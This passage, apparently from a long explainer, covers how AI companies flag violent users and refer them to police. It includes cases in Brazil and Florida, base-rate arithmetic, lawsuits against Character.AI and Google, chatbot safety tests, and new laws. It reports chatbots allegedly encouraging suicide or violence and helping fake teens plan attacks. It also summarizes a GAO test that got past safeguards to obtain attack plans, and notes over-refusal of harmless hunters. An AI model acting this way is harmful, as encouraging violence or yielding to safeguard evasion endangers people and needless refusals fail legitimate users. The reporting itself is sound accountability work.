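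With suicidal users, OpenAI had instead let ChatGPT keep talking. The difference makes sense if ChatGPT would otherwise feed a violent fantasy, as it allegedly did with Van Rootselaar. But someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may also need to talk, and ending the chat could teach them to hide those thoughts.

Another advantage of pausing an account after several ended chats is that it treats repetition as a warning sign. Van Rootselaar made many requests that were refused, but they are not known to have brought her second account to a reviewer. A pause might have interrupted her, though she could have continued with another company's AI.

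## What happens after a company reports a user

A referral can lead to an arrest, while pausing or closing an account affects only what the user can do on ChatGPT. OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or over two a day, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The few referrals whose details are public all led to arrests. In two of those cases, the police reportedly received only the user's half of the conversation.

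### What the figure of 200 leaves out

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, found that OpenAI gave almost no detail about the referrals. It didn't disclose the countries or police agencies involved, the figures for earlier quarters, the share of referrals that concerned a threat to a particular person, or the number that led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. OpenAI may not know how many were mistaken, because police have no general duty to report back.

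OpenAI publishes more about police requests for user data than about its own referrals to police. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025 lists 62 granted requests for conversations, covering 84 accounts. Referrals arguably need more explanation, because no judge approves them.

Referrals also seem to outnumber the requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests, an average of 87 a quarter. It made more than twice that many referrals in the following quarter. If most referrals include some of the user's messages, OpenAI now gives conversations to police on its own initiative more often than on request.

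OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has promised a new one every six months after that. The report is supposed to explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings" but, as Rijo points out, has not committed to any particular statistic, so it can decide which findings to include.

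The public would learn little from examples alone, because OpenAI would choose them. Its October announcement already had this problem. To support its claim about violent plots, the company linked to news reports about a man in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Florida case is almost certainly that of Darren Zhou, whom *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* (Berrien) describes as a South Palm Beach man. Local police had received the reports on both men by mid-June, so neither report can be among the referrals OpenAI counted from July to September.

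### The farmer in Espírito Santo

For about two months in 2026, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police did not name, allegedly wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. Investigators believe he wanted to stop paying child support and planned to hire a gunman (Correio Braziliense, *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato*, 2026). *FBI emite alerta e Polícia Civil prende pai* (Bezerra, 2026) reported that the man had no contact with the boy and had told ChatGPT he owned a gun, rope and cyanide. Police say he also wrote about attacking schools, churches and public officials and killing as many people as possible.

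OpenAI gave the information to the FBI. The FBI sent it to a cybercrime unit in Brazil's Ministry of Justice, which passed it to the state police. In 2025 heise online had asked whether OpenAI would contact police where a user lived or where the company was based, and in this case it contacted the latter. The state police received the warning on June 16, and officers arrested the man on June 19. The messages mentioned June 20 as the date of the crimes, so a delay of a few days at any stage could have made the warning useless.

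The two newspapers describe his response differently. In Correio Braziliense's account, he admitted talking to the chatbot but denied that he meant to kill his son. In Bezerra's, he denied the content of the messages, which may mean he denied writing them.

Police seized his phone to compare its contents with the messages and to find out whether he had hired anyone. A payment to a gunman would be evidence of a real plan, whatever he had meant by his messages to ChatGPT. It is unclear what they found.

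The authorities held him for 54 days. They released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son, according to a BBC report that Rijo cites through a Kyrgyz news site. The conditions suggest that a court still saw some risk but thought it could be managed outside prison. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

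ChatGPT's replies could change what the user's messages seem to mean. If a man types "the 20th", he may be announcing the date of a murder or answering a question about the plot of a story. ChatGPT may also have suggested parts of the plan that he then repeated. The replies could also hurt his defense if ChatGPT urged him several times to get help and he kept choosing a method. OpenAI's reviewers read the text around a flagged message, and the company has complained when families quoted conversations selectively.

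It is reasonable to leave the replies out, since sending less is a common privacy precaution and the user's own words are the best evidence of what the user wants. But without the replies, police can't see, at least at first, whether ChatGPT encouraged or helped the suspect. They can get the replies from the suspect's phone if the conversations are still on it. Otherwise they need the company's cooperation or a court order, which can take a foreign police force months to get, and the suspect may be in jail during that time.

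### Darren Zhou

The Brazilian lawyer's complaint about missing replies is plausible because the same thing happened in Florida. In May 2026, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of Zhou's ChatGPT messages without the chatbot's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report.

Zhou was 25 and had worked as an analyst at Goldman Sachs. He first told ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship, his former girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went. Then he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. The South Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a plan to wait for her in a gym parking lot and, if she rejected him, to shoot her and then himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. These messages included a target, a means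 and a time, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's older, stricter test.

His lawyer later said Zhou had not owned any guns. OpenAI's reviewers could not check this from the chat, and it would have been reckless to assume he was lying.

The police could also check evidence outside the chat log. Deputies visited the former girlfriend, who was 21 and lived in Lake Worth Beach. She described Zhou as jealous and controlling, and said she had broken up with him by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person. She had saved screenshots of many of the menacing texts, which he had sent from app-generated phone numbers. One officer had concluded from the chat log that Zhou was rehearsing and planning rather than venting. The screenshots were better evidence than the chat log because they showed he was already harassing her.

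Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill, and unlawful use of a phone. He faced up to 25 years in prison. Under the plea agreement of August 13, he avoided prison and the court withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction. He received eight years of probation with two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

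The Asia Business Daily and 박 both say the user threatened in March to kill her by the end of the month. By May he was threatening her family too. If the March date is right, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the messages. OpenAI's software may have missed the early threats, or reviewers may have taken them seriously only after he repeated them.

### A threat to a sheriff's office

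Anthropic has also told police about a user's conversation with Claude. Deputies in Florida then arrested the woman at home, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, cites local coverage of the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, the 30-year-old from Bonita Springs allegedly wrote that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. Twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was done and that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers decided to alert the police.

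Prosecuting her for written threats, a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years, raises a legal problem. Florida's law applies when someone sends a threat in a way that lets another person view it. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said she had told officers that she used Claude like a "diary", so she may not have expected anyone to read what she wrote. If no human reviewed conversations with Claude, it would be hard to argue that another person could have viewed hers. So Anthropic's safety review may be the reason an outburst like this could be a crime. Zhou pleaded guilty to a similar charge, so his case didn't test this argument, and he had also sent menacing texts to a real person.

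Her messages were more urgent than Zhou's or the Brazilian's. In one, she named a target, claimed to have a new gun and suggested she had run out of patience, so Anthropic had good reason to act quickly. Whether she should face prison for that message is a separate question. Published accounts don't establish whether she had the gun.

### Did the referrals prevent violence?

When police arrest someone before an attack, no one can find out whether the attack would have happened. The Zhou referral is the most likely of the three to have done some good, because it ended harassment that was already under way, a benefit whether or not he would have killed her. In the other two cases, whether the referral did any good depends mostly on what police found outside the chat log.

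Mistaken referrals are much less likely than accurate ones to become public. Suppose officers visit a novelist, see the manuscript, apologize and leave. The novelist may be too embarrassed to mention it, and the police and the company have no reason to publicize it. The public cases therefore probably make referrals look more accurate than they are.

OpenAI could partly correct for this in its Community Safety Report by asking police what happened and publishing the totals. The most useful number would be how often officers found evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon or threats to the intended victim. The number of cases police closed without taking action would also help. Both would be more informative than a few examples, though neither would measure errors exactly, because officers can miss a real plan.

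### Why most flags are wrong

An even smaller share of flags is correct when attackers are rarer than in the earlier example with 10 million users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A classifier flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 900 planners and about a million harmless people, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

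Sending all of these to the police would be useless, but human review can make referrals much more accurate. Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of the flagged planners and wrongly refer one in a thousand of the flagged harmless users. The police would then receive reports on 720 planners and 1,000 harmless people, so 42% of referrals would be correct. The other 280 planners would go unreported, 100 because the classifier missed them and 180 because reviewers dismissed them.

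A company could find more planners by lowering either of two thresholds. The first is the score at which the classifier flags a user. Suppose lowering it raises the share of planners flagged from 90% to 95%, but also raises the share of harmless users flagged from 0.1% to 0.5%. The second is the test reviewers use to decide whom to refer. Suppose the company loosens that test and leaves the classifier alone, so that reviewers refer 90% of flagged planners instead of 80%, but wrongly refer 0.5% of harmless users instead of 0.1%. The table shows the effect of each change on its own, and what would happen if reviewers became less careful.

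| Invented scenario | Planners referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Lower score for a flag | 760 | 5,000 | 13% |
| Looser referral test | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Reviewers wrongly refer ten in every thousand harmless users | 720 | 10,000 | 7% |

Lowering the cutoff score finds 40 more planners but refers 4,000 more harmless people to the police, or 100 for each additional planner. Loosening the referral test refers about 44 more harmless people for each additional planner. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims of a school shooting might accept either tradeoff. But the police have limited time, and if only one referral in seven is right, officers may start to treat them all as routine.

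Keeping reviewers alert is harder than hiring enough of them. At five minutes a flag, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours to review, or a year's work for roughly 40 people, which a large company can afford. But each reviewer would read nearly 100 flagged conversations a day and find a user with a real plan about once every two weeks, after more than a thousand harmless users. After correctly dismissing that many cases, a reviewer will find it easy to dismiss the next one.

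A user who isn't planning an attack may still be harming someone. Zhou was harassing his former girlfriend, whether or not he would have killed her. A referral can also help someone who isn't planning an attack, for example if a police officer gets them to a doctor.

Even if every OpenAI referral had been mistaken, the police would have heard about a little over 200 harmless people in three months, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Far more harmless people may have had their conversations read, since reviewers also see flags that they dismiss. The published total is reassuring about mistaken referrals, which are the rarer and more serious harm, but not about this loss of privacy.

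### Objections to reporting more users

In August 2025, some critics objected to any review of private conversations. Some objections to reporting more users don't depend on that view, and they can apply even to a company that makes few mistakes.

One risk is that people will stop telling chatbots what they think. Articles about referrals probably make this more likely. Dellinger, for example, uses the Florida arrest to warn readers against treating a chatbot as a therapist.

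So far, the fear of being reported doesn't seem to have silenced everyone. Zhou, the Brazilian and the woman in Bonita Springs all allegedly wrote openly about killing people after OpenAI had publicly described its referrals. But some of them may have been so open only because they didn't know that staff could read their messages. The Bonita Springs woman's remark about a diary suggests that she, at least, didn't know. A clear warning inside the chatbot would be fairer to users, though it would also make more of them hold back.

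Critics warned in 2025 that police can make a mental health crisis worse, and both Florida cases could have involved such a crisis. The Bonita Springs messages could have come from someone close to suicide as easily as from someone about to attack. Zhou allegedly planned to kill himself as well as his former girlfriend. In Bonita Springs, the officers who came to the door worked for the office the woman had allegedly threatened.

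Supporters of referrals can argue that few people besides police could safely visit someone who says they have a new gun. That argument is strong only for the most urgent cases. OpenAI's Trusted Contact alerts cover only self-harm. For an adult who talks about hurting others, the company has described no step between closing the account and calling the police. It could ask users to name someone it may also contact about threats to others, although that would be dangerous if the contact were the intended victim. It could also ask for a mental health crisis team instead of officers, if its staff knew which areas had one.

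OpenAI uses one referral policy for users in many countries, but it can't control what each country's police do with a user's name. In Espírito Santo, the alleged threats included attacks on public officials, which any police force would take seriously. A government that jails its critics might call much milder language a threat to officials. Sending the report to the FBI first gives American authorities a chance to stop it from reaching such a government, but it also gives them the private conversations of foreigners who may have had no other contact with the United States. OpenAI could ease these concerns by publishing the number of referrals by country.

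Users who want to avoid being reported can also switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Some AI models are free to download, and companies can't read conversations with a model that runs on the user's own computer. Users who switch also lose the refusals and hotline numbers that a company's chatbot may give.

Most people probably won't go to that trouble, and those who are angry or desperate late at night may be the least likely to. A referral system can still catch them. But careful planners have more reason to leave than harmless users, so the system could become less accurate as more people learn about it. If half the planners in the invented example left and everyone else stayed, reviewers would refer 360 planners and the same 1,000 harmless people. The share of correct referrals would fall from 42% to 26%, even though the classifier and the reviewers worked as well as before.

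## What Character.AI, Google, Anthropic and other companies did

The Tumbler Ridge shooter told ChatGPT that she would switch to another AI model, and anyone whose account OpenAI closes can do the same. The next company's rules determine whether its staff read a threat or tell anyone about it. Some other AI companies have also faced lawsuits over users' deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI ten months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and in March 2026 a father sued Google over his son's conversations with its chatbot, Gemini.

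### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, talked for months to one based on *Game of Thrones* before he killed himself in February 2024. Some of the conversations were sexual, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia sued that October. The defendants were Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both founders now work, according to the television station KION.

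Sewell's case put pressure on Character.AI over what its characters would say to a child and whether a parent would find out. There was little pressure on the company to call the police about dangerous users, because Sewell is not known to have threatened anyone else.

On January 7, 2026, the defendants agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the court filings.

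### From hotline links to a ban on chat for minors

Character.AI announced its first changes when the suit became news. It promised more control over how minors used its characters, more moderation and better detection of talk about self-harm. The announcement did not mention Sewell, but the company linked to it from a post offering condolences to his family, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

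Within months, Character.AI also gave teenagers a separate model with stricter limits on romantic and suggestive content, and stopped them from editing a character's replies to get around those limits. It also showed a link to a suicide prevention line when a conversation touched on suicide or self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

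In March 2025 Character.AI added Parental Insights, which sends parents regular reports on how long their teenager spends on the site and with which characters. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) noted that the feature is optional and that the teenager can withdraw the parent's access. Such a report could have shown Garcia that her son was spending hours with one character, but not that he was thinking about suicide. OpenAI's parental alerts, introduced six months later, are meant to warn parents about suicidal thoughts.

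Character.AI went much further on October 29, 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then it would limit their chats, at first to two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos with the characters. MLex (2025) reported that the company would also introduce age checks and fund a nonprofit to research the safety of AI entertainment.

Unlike alerts, a ban works without anyone having to recognize a crisis in a conversation, but the company has to know who is under 18. Garcia called its plan for checking ages "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved" (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Fortune (2025) that the ban was a "good first step" but raised similar doubts.

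That same month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had reported on a Character.AI chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Users had held more than 3,000 conversations with it. The chatbot kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later removed it.

The company's rules are also unclear about what minors can do now. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' policies, saved the community guidelines in May 2026 and found the same text in October. The guidelines still describe a special model for users under 18, with fewer characters to chat with, almost a year after the company was due to end open-ended chat for minors. The passage may refer to the features teenagers kept, or the company may have forgotten to update it.

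Newer allegations are mostly about conversations from before the ban. A suit by Kentucky's attorney general quotes chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried and failed to reproduce this behavior in October 2026. That fits the company's claim that it has added safeguards, but one reporter's attempt is weak evidence about a site with so many characters.

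Dupré (2026) reported on October 13, in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, that Character.AI was bankrupt after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble earning revenue. Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

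A buyer could reverse much of what Character.AI changed. The company ended open-ended chat for minors voluntarily, so a new owner might bring it back unless a law or the bankruptcy court prevented it. The stored conversations may also be worth money. Users who confided in a character agreed to let one company keep their messages, and may not have thought about who would own them if that company went bankrupt.

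### Jonathan Gavalas and Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, killed himself on October 2, 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, says Gemini had drawn him into a delusion over about seven weeks. Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California on March 4, 2026 (IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*). It appears to be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. CBS News reported that, according to the complaint, Jonathan believed he had a conscious "AI wife", and Gemini convinced him that he could be with her by dying.

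The suit also claims that Gemini sent Gavalas to a storage facility near Miami's main airport to cause a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no records or witnesses (O'Brien, 2026). His father says the chatbot turned him into an "armed operative in an imagined war". Gemini allegedly sent him back to the same storage facility the day before he died. He is not known to have hurt anyone else.

If the complaint describes Gavalas's conversations fairly, they contained more for a reviewer to act on than Stein-Erik Soelberg's published ones, because they involved a specific place and act. A reviewer might still have taken them for a thriller that a user was writing with a chatbot, especially since Gemini allegedly supplied much of the plot. The best clue that they weren't fiction would have been a message showing that Gavalas had gone to the places Gemini named.

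Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide* reports the allegation that the man's talk of violence and suicide did not trigger any human review at Google. His family can read the conversations and knows whether anyone contacted them. But they need Google's cooperation or a court order to see the internal records that would show whether software flagged him and, if it did, whether anyone reviewed the flag.

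Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The hotline referrals have the same weakness as OpenAI's in the Raine case, and the reminder that he was talking to an AI is an even weaker defense. Gavalas allegedly believed that he was married to an AI, so the reminder did not contradict his belief. He needed to hear that Gemini was not conscious, that no war was going on and that dying would not bring them together.

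The company also said that Gemini is "designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm" and that it would keep improving its safeguards, but its statement included no specific changes. No ruling in the case appears to be public.

### What each company says about danger

The table lists what six companies say they do and a few facts from known cases. Where an entry is marked "Not checked", the company may well have a public rule on the point.

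| Company and chatbot | Threats to others | Self-harm | Human review | Parents or contacts | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Bans promotion of real-world violence | Links to a suicide prevention line | Yes, alongside automated tools | Weekly report on a teenager's use, if switched on | May report users "in serious cases"; gives no test |
| Google (Gemini) | Says Gemini is designed not to encourage violence | Says Gemini gave Gavalas a crisis hotline | Not checked; the Gavalas suit alleges there was none | Not checked | Not checked |
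| Anthropic (Claude) | Software flagged a threat in Florida | Not checked | Reviewers decided to report the Florida user | Not checked | May share data to prevent serious harm to people or property |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Bans its AIs from promoting or helping with violence | Not checked | Not checked | Parents can monitor or turn off a teenager's AI chats | Contacted police more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, across all its services |
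| Microsoft (Copilot) | Says new safety features have improved its answers | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI (Grok) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Character.AI's rule on reporting users to the police is a single sentence. According to ConductAtlas, the guidelines don't define a serious case, describe how staff decide or offer an appeal. Under such a vague rule, reviewers can choose whether to report a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who had not given a date, and nobody outside the company could show that they had broken the rule. OpenAI had a more specific test, which Canadian ministers could question the company about.

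The rule also covers users who break the guidelines, which forbid not only endangering people but also hateful content, computer viruses and giving legal or tax advice. Character.AI is unlikely to report a user to the police for giving tax advice, but users can't tell from the text which violations it would report. Anthropic's wording is narrower because it is limited to preventing serious harm.

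Meta's figure of more than 800 contacts comes from the Guardian report in the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. It isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's apparently similar rate of more than 200 referrals a quarter, because Meta counted only possible school attacks, while OpenAI counted all its referrals. Meta also owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and didn't break the total down by service, so perhaps none of its reports began with a chatbot conversation. Only the company can see and report a threat in a private chat with an AI, whereas other people can do so on a social network.

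### Testing ten chatbots with imaginary attackers

Written rules don't show how a chatbot responds to someone who seems dangerous. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, and the news network CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Their researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, Daniel in the United States and Liam in Europe. *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* (Hart, 2026) reports that the 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, included school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues.

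Each test had four steps, according to a CNN description quoted in a discussion forum post, *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence* (highplainsdem, 2026). The boy first asked questions that suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past attacks, a possible target and finally weapons. The prompts also contained clues such as racist remarks or the slang of men who blame women for their loneliness, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Phoenix Ikner asked questions in a similar order on the morning of the Florida State University shooting, so the test measured whether a chatbot could connect a practical question with the alarming ones before it.

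Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, on average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of answers and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity, an AI search service, helped every time, Meta AI 97% of the time and ChatGPT 61%. Only Claude and My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, refused more often than they helped. Claude was also the only one that regularly tried to talk the boys out of violence, doing so in 76% of its answers.

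A chatbot can evidently detect distress without refusing to help. CNN found that some of the chatbots expressed concern or suggested mental health support, then gave the location of a school or advice about guns in the same short exchange.

CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it encouraged violence in seven cases. In one, it suggested that the user "use a gun" on a health insurance company's chief executive. Character.AI replied that it displays prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional. That answer is reasonable for an adult who has asked for a crime story, but less convincing for a boy who has just said he is upset and asked about real people, because a chatbot that stays in character may treat a real plan as part of the story.

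Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was due to take effect by November 25, in the middle of the testing period. If the researchers ran some of their Character.AI tests after that date, either a supposed 13-year-old got past the ban or the researchers had used an account with an adult's age.

Snapchat's My AI runs on OpenAI's technology, and Gizmodo calls it "just a ChatGPT wrapper". Yet it refused more than half the time, while ChatGPT usually helped, which suggests that refusals depend on more than the choice of model. One of My AI's answers was that it could not provide information about buying guns. Like OpenAI's October limits for teenagers, a flat rule like this also turns away harmless people, including hunters.

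The study doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse harmless users, because it had no comparison group of boys asking about maps or hunting rifles for innocent reasons. A chatbot that refused every question would have had a perfect score for refusals. Gizmodo also described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigor, and OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading". Pointing out that some of the help was public information, such as a campus map, is as weak a defense here as it was in Ikner's case.

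The test also didn't cover how companies monitor accounts internally. A company's software might have flagged Daniel's account while its chatbot was still answering him. Claude's good score and Meta AI's poor one therefore aren't evidence of how well Anthropic or Meta finds and reports dangerous users.

### Whether the answers have improved since

The companies say their chatbots have changed since those tests. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. But newer models are not always safer. In a separate comparison covering self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse, 53% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 contained harmful content, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4, according to slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union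 program.

CCDH wondered whether Claude would still do as well, because Anthropic had since weakened a longstanding safety pledge. That alone is a poor reason to expect worse answers, since a company can change its promises without changing how its chatbot responds to a teenager looking for a gun.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, ran a tougher test, secretly, on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After getting around their safeguards, it got a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Two plans involved a bomb and two involved the electrical grid. The office labeled the results with letters instead of names, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

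The two tests cover different kinds of users. Daniel and Liam didn't hide what they were thinking, and a chatbot could have stopped them by taking them at their word. The government's testers worked around the safeguards, so Claude could do well against the boys and still fail against a patient adult. For someone like Ikner, who asked his questions openly, the CCDH test is the better guide.

### Whose cases led to the changes

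Character.AI's first measures clearly followed its own case. The company introduced them when the Setzer suit was filed in 2024, before OpenAI had faced a wrongful death suit or explained when it would call the police.

Character.AI's ban on chat for minors is harder to trace to one cause. It came a year after Garcia sued, within weeks of the report on the Epstein chatbot, and one month after OpenAI released its parental controls. The company mentioned questions from regulators. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had sent orders to several companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Google's parent company and Meta, asking how their chatbots affect young people. By late October, Meta had introduced controls that let parents monitor or disable teenagers' chats with its AI, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

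These companies have very different products but acted within weeks of the same official letter, so the letter is a more likely trigger than any one of their cases. But publicity about the deaths of Sewell and Adam had probably helped to get regulators involved. OpenAI's controls may also have put pressure on its competitors to offer parents something.

There is much less evidence that the outcry over Tumbler Ridge changed how other companies deal with the police. Meta's 800 contacts all date from 2025, before the shooting. Character.AI's sentence about reporting users stayed the same from May to October 2026, though the company may have changed it between February and May. Anthropic reported the woman in Florida seven months after the shooting, but it isn't known whether the company would have done the same a year earlier.

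Other cases may have put no pressure on any particular company. In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after allegedly spending months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. The Irish Examiner and Security Management describe the attack without naming the chatbot. Unless investigators identify the company, the public can't ask whether its software flagged him or whether anyone read what he wrote.

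## Laws and government lawsuits that press companies to act

Most of the company rules described so far are voluntary, so a company can weaken or drop them. Legislators in the United States and Canada have started to write some of these rules into law. They have considered three requirements: that a chatbot respond well to a user in crisis, that its operator give statistics to the government, and that its operator report dangerous users to the police. These requirements are separate, so a company could show a hotline number to every suicidal user and file a complete annual report without ever telling the police about a planned shooting.

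| Law or bill | Respond to a user in crisis | Report statistics to the state | Report a dangerous user to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 5, 2025 | Yes, for suicide and self-harm | No | No |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026 | Yes, for suicide and self-harm | Yes, every year from July 1, 2027 | No |
| Canada's Bill C-34, not yet law | Yes, including for threats to others | Yes, including the number of reports to police | No duty, but guidelines on when a company "should" do it |

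### New York and California

New York's law covers AI companions, which are systems that simulate a lasting human relationship with a user. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* forbids companies to offer one without a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help such as the 988 crisis line. Companies must make "reasonable efforts", so missing one user does not automatically break the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). The penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

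California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, requires companies to have a similar protocol and publish it. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that it isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

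SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably falls under the law, since Adam Raine first used it for schoolwork and ended up confiding in it for months.

From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. Like OpenAI's count in the Raine case, this figure is not very informative, because it leaves out everyone the software missed and includes people who didn't need help. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill had two more useful requirements, which the final law leaves out. Companies would have had to report how often users or chatbots brought up suicidal thoughts, and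 to have outside auditors check their systems regularly.

Work on both laws began before Adam's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had included New York's in that year's budget, and State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was public by then, and the two laws fit her son's case well. Their crisis rules don't mention threats to other people, so they would not help in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

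### Other American bills

The PAUSE Act, a California bill, would go further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would require companies to have a system for "credible crisis expressions", which include statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm others. The chatbot would have to show the user a warning.

The federal bills address other problems. The GUARD Act, as published on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, would make it an offense to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide or imminent violence. That concerns ChatGPT's answers to someone like Phoenix Ikner more than OpenAI's silence about him. The CHATBOT Act would require family accounts and parental consent for children under 13, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act is less like a referral law than its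 name suggests. It would require companies to report dangerous behavior by their AI systems, such as attempts to evade human control, to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS.

State legislatures are considering many more bills. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts them under six broad headings, including age verification, harm prevention and data protection. Police referral isn't one of the six, though a bill listed under harm prevention could include it.

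### What Canada has proposed

Canada had no law on the subject when its ministers summoned OpenAI in February 2026. An earlier online harms bill had failed to pass before the 2025 election, CKOM reported. Previous versions of the bill dealt mainly with social media, and The Logic pointed out that adding chatbots would mean regulating much more intimate conversations.

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante (2026) argued that Parliament had set no clear legal framework for what AI companies must do when their systems detect dangerous behavior. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, published the piece on its website on May 27, but the opinion is hers and not necessarily the clinic's. She was responding to the chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George, which wanted to ban children under 16 from using AI tools. She wrote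 that a ban would not settle what a company must do about an alarming user of any age. It also would not have applied to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 17 when OpenAI closed her account.

Two weeks later, the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls the bill's provisions on notifying police a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill covers large chatbots that can simulate a lasting relationship, and the government could add smaller ones that pose a significant risk.

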